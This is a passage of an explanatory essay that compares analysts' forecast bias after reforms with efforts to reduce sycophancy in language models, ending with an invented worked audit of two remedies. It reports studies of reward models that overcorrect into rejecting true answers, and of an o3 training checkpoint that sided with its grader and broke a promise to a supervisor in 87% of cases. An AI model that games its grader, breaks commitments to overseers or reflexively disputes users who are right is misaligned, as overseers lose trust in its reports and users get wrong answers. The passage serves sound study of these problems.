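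One plausible reason for the loss of accuracy is that research lost much of its funding from investment banking. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, cite estimates that investment banks cut research spending by more than 40% from its 2000 level. The banks employed 15% to 20% fewer analysts and cut analysts' pay by a third or more. An analyst with less time and help can be more honest and still make larger errors.

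### Forecasts for a future employer

After a remedy blocks one form of a bias, the bias can also reappear in another output or toward another judge, which is called displacement. Horton and colleagues looked for displacement among analysts who cover banks, because some of the companies they cover could hire them.

Horton and colleagues studied 228 analysts from 1999 to 2006, all at brokerages outside the top tier. Each analyst covered some companies with a stock research department, which were possible employers, and some without one. They measured each forecast's bias relative to that of top-tier analysts covering the same company, then compared the two groups of companies.

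The analysts' first forecasts of the year were more optimistic for possible employers by 9% of the top-tier analysts' typical error, and their last forecasts were more pessimistic by 22.6% of that error. If the typical error was 10 cents a share, the first forecast was about 0.9 cents higher and the last about 2.3 cents lower. Ke and Yu had found the same pattern.

The pattern grew stronger after the settlement. On the same scale, first forecasts for possible employers became 16.8% more optimistic and last forecasts 15.5% more pessimistic. Horton and colleagues suggest that budget cuts left fewer good jobs, so analysts had more reason to please the banks that might hire them. The result was similar when the researchers excluded companies that had lost analysts, which is evidence against another possible explanation, reduced competition between analysts.

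Analysts who issued lower final forecasts for possible employers were more likely to move to a higher-status brokerage, but early optimism made no difference. The forecasting database identifies brokerages only by code, so Horton and colleagues could not check whether analysts joined the banks they had favoured.

The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not strong. The changes in the final forecasts are significant only at the 10% level. The top-tier analysts used as a benchmark worked at the kind of firm the settlement targeted, so a change in their forecasts could look like a change in everyone else's. Because the 228 analysts worked elsewhere, the settlement probably affected them through the job market. The study doesn't show the same people moving their bias from one output to another.

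### The reward that the reforms left in place

The settlement restricted banking pay but not trading commissions. *Broker Trading Volume* examines what those commissions rewarded from 2011 to 2015, using daily trading records for 18 brokerages and about 1,400 US companies. For each earnings forecast, the researchers calculated the share of the stock's trading that went through the analyst's firm from the day before the forecast to five days after it.

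More optimistic forecasts brought in more trading. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of optimism raised the firm's share of all trading by 1.1% of its average, which was 5.31%. If 10 million shares were traded that week, the firm would handle about 5,800 more of them. The same percentile move in the forecast's accuracy raised the share by 1.3%, and the same move in the analyst's accuracy the year before raised it by 2.2%. Commissions therefore rewarded both optimism and accuracy, though an analyst can more easily raise a forecast than make it more accurate.

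Analysts who generated less trading were more likely to move down to a smaller or lower-status firm. Analysts whose optimism brought in more trading one year became more optimistic the next. A sincere optimist would have little reason to change like this, so it is fairly good evidence that analysts respond to the reward for generating trading. Reinforcement learning changes a model in a similar way.

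Agrawal and Chen had found no link between a firm's reliance on commissions and its analysts' quarterly forecasts. *Broker Trading Volume* can detect a smaller effect because it compares forecasts within the same firm. But its data start eight years after the settlement, so it shows that commissions remained a source of bias but not that their influence had grown.

Removing commissions would also have a drawback. European rules now require fund managers to pay for research directly, which weakens the reward for optimism, but some investors argue that they can no longer reward good research as precisely as they could with commissions. A developer who stops using user ratings faces the same trade-off.

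### Models that learn to disagree

A model can do better on a sycophancy test by disagreeing with everyone. This is most likely when the training examples are one-sided. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always gave the right answer and the model confirmed it. The model then confirmed wrong answers too. Examples in which the user is always wrong could teach a model to reject right answers as well.

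Mixing right and wrong suggestions guards against both habitual agreement and habitual disagreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) paired every training prompt containing a wrong opinion with one containing the same question and the right opinion.

Removing only the unwanted agreement may be hard. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in five public reward models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations for answers that agreed with a user's suggestion and for answers that did not. This gave them a direction associated with agreement, which they removed from the activations before the model calculated its score.

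The next test measured how often each reward model gave its highest score to the answer the user suggested. It paired wrong suggestions with questions the reward model could answer correctly without help, and right suggestions with questions it had got wrong.

| Reward model and test | Follows a wrong suggestion, before | After | Follows a right suggestion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, general knowledge | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
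| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school mathematics | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, general knowledge | 21.9% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed reasoning | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |

In the first row, the reward model followed right suggestions much more often than wrong ones before the edit. After it, the model followed both about equally often, so it had lost most of its ability to distinguish them. Across all five reward models and four tests, the edit reduced agreement with wrong suggestions in 17 of 20 cases and with right ones in 18.

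Fein and colleagues edited reward models and did not train a chatbot on them, so their results don't show a chatbot disputing true statements. But a reward model that undervalues agreement with users who are right would push a chatbot toward doing so.

The same paper gives a clearer example of developers overcorrecting. Older reward models favoured long answers, so developers chose training data to remove that preference. AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56% of the time when it was long-winded.

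Tests on chat models suggest the same conclusion. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and added the right answer as a user's tentative suggestion. Models trained with the paper's method accepted the correction in 65% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. On one model, only asking for step-by-step reasoning led to slightly more accepted corrections (75% against 72%), but that approach was poor at resisting wrong suggestions.

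*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models gave in to unsupported pressure and whether they revised an answer when the user supplied real evidence. Remedies that reduced giving in often reduced revision in response to evidence too, even when the researchers tried to improve both behaviours at once. They found that the two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the network. Separating them gave modest improvements that varied from model to model.

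The size of the trade-off also depends on how much the model may write before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers, and finds that the balance between them changes with this limit. When a model has room to reason, even an uninformative challenge can prompt it to find its own mistake. A tester should therefore allow the same reply length before and after a remedy, preferably the length that real users get.

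### A new judge to please

Replacing the user with another judge can make the model biased toward that judge instead. A chatbot might stop flattering users and start writing whatever an automated grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, nobody can tell from the answers whether the model is following the grader or the developer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two with a three-step method that changed what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used saved copies from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

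1. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader preferred one coding style and that users preferred the opposite one. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, which did not mention anyone's preferences, and compared the code.

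If the documents concern single and double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, because the users wanted the opposite in both cases. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

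Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

Højmark and colleagues then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finished tasks and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

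| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Its honesty in the other condition therefore depended heavily on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A test that appeared to reward honesty could have made this model seem trustworthy.

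The rise over training was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The method is better at detecting changes than at measuring how far a model favours the grader. When the researchers trained another model to please users, the method still showed it slightly favouring the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

These experiments give developers a reason to check any remedy with a judge that wasn't used in training. But the experiments were about coding, and the released version of o3 went through further training, so they don't show that an AI judge would make a chatbot less honest with its users.

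### A worked audit

The following numbers are invented. A developer has a chatbot that often accepts users' mistakes and is considering two remedies. Remedy A trains the model on factual questions and writing tasks in which half the users are right and half are wrong, and rewards correct answers. Remedy B subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the model agrees with a user in conversation.

The auditor writes 1,000 new factual questions and asks each one with no opinion, with a right opinion and with a wrong one. The auditor also asks for leaflets that take a false claim for granted, because models tend to be more sycophantic when they carry out tasks than when they answer questions. Finally, the AI judge used in training and a panel of experts each compare 400 pairs of answers from before and after each remedy. The experts contributed nothing to training and don't know which answers came after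 the remedy.

| Measure | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the user gives no opinion | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Agrees when the user is right | 95% | 93% | 76% |
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| Correct when the user is wrong | 56% | 80% | 84% |
| Repeats the false claim in a leaflet | 60% | 28% | 57% |
| Training judge prefers the new answer | – | 66% | 71% |
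| Expert panel prefers the new answer | – | 63% | 46% |

Remedy B would score best on a test with only mistaken users, but it also makes the model reject far more true statements. With Remedy B, the model is correct 76% of the time when a user suggests the right answer, compared with 82% when the user suggests nothing, which is a clear sign of overcorrection.

Before the remedy, the odds that the model agreed were 19 to 1 when the user was right and 2 to 3 when the user was wrong. Remedy B divides both by 6, giving 19 to 6 (76%) and 1 to 9 (10%). By the training formula, a flat penalty of about 1.8 has this effect if β is 1 and all the questions are alike. The odds of agreeing are still 28.5 times higher when the user is right, so the model is no better at telling right users from wrong ones. Under Remedy A, that ratio rises to about 75.

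Subtracting the percentages would have hidden this, because the gap between agreement with users who are right and users who are wrong grows from 55 to 66 points under Remedy B, which looks like progress.

Whether Remedy B improves accuracy depends on how often users are right. If s is the share of users who are right,

accuracy = s × agreement when right + (1 − s) × correct when wrong

Remedy B raises accuracy from 75.5% to 80% when half the users are right, but lowers it from 87% to 78% when 80% are right, which may be closer to ordinary use. It lowers accuracy whenever more than about 60% of users are right. Remedy A raises accuracy in both cases, to 86.5% and 90%.

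Remedy B's penalty applied only to conversation, and the leaflets show that the model still repeats false claims almost as often when it carries out a task. The training judge favors Remedy B's answers, but the experts chose them in 46% of 400 comparisons, which is within the margin of error (about 5 points) of an even split. Both judges favor Remedy A's answers by similar margins.

The auditor should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results. Here, a remedy might have to at least halve agreement with mistaken users, both in conversation and in leaflets. Agreement with users who are right, and accuracy when the user gives no opinion, could each fall by no more than 3 points. The experts would also have to prefer the new answers. Remedy A passes, and its 2-point drop in agreement with users who are right may be due to chance. Remedy B meets the target for mistaken users in conversation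 and stays accurate when the user gives no opinion, but it fails the other tests.

The improvement under Remedy A could still come from the extra training rather than from what the training rewarded. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* includes a suitable control, in which the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same prompts but shuffled which answer counted as better. If that copy improves as much as the one trained under Remedy A, the new reward did not cause the improvement.

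Remedy A also leaves the false claim in 28% of leaflets. The developer could add more writing tasks to the training data, but the auditor would then need new questions and new leaflets for the next test.
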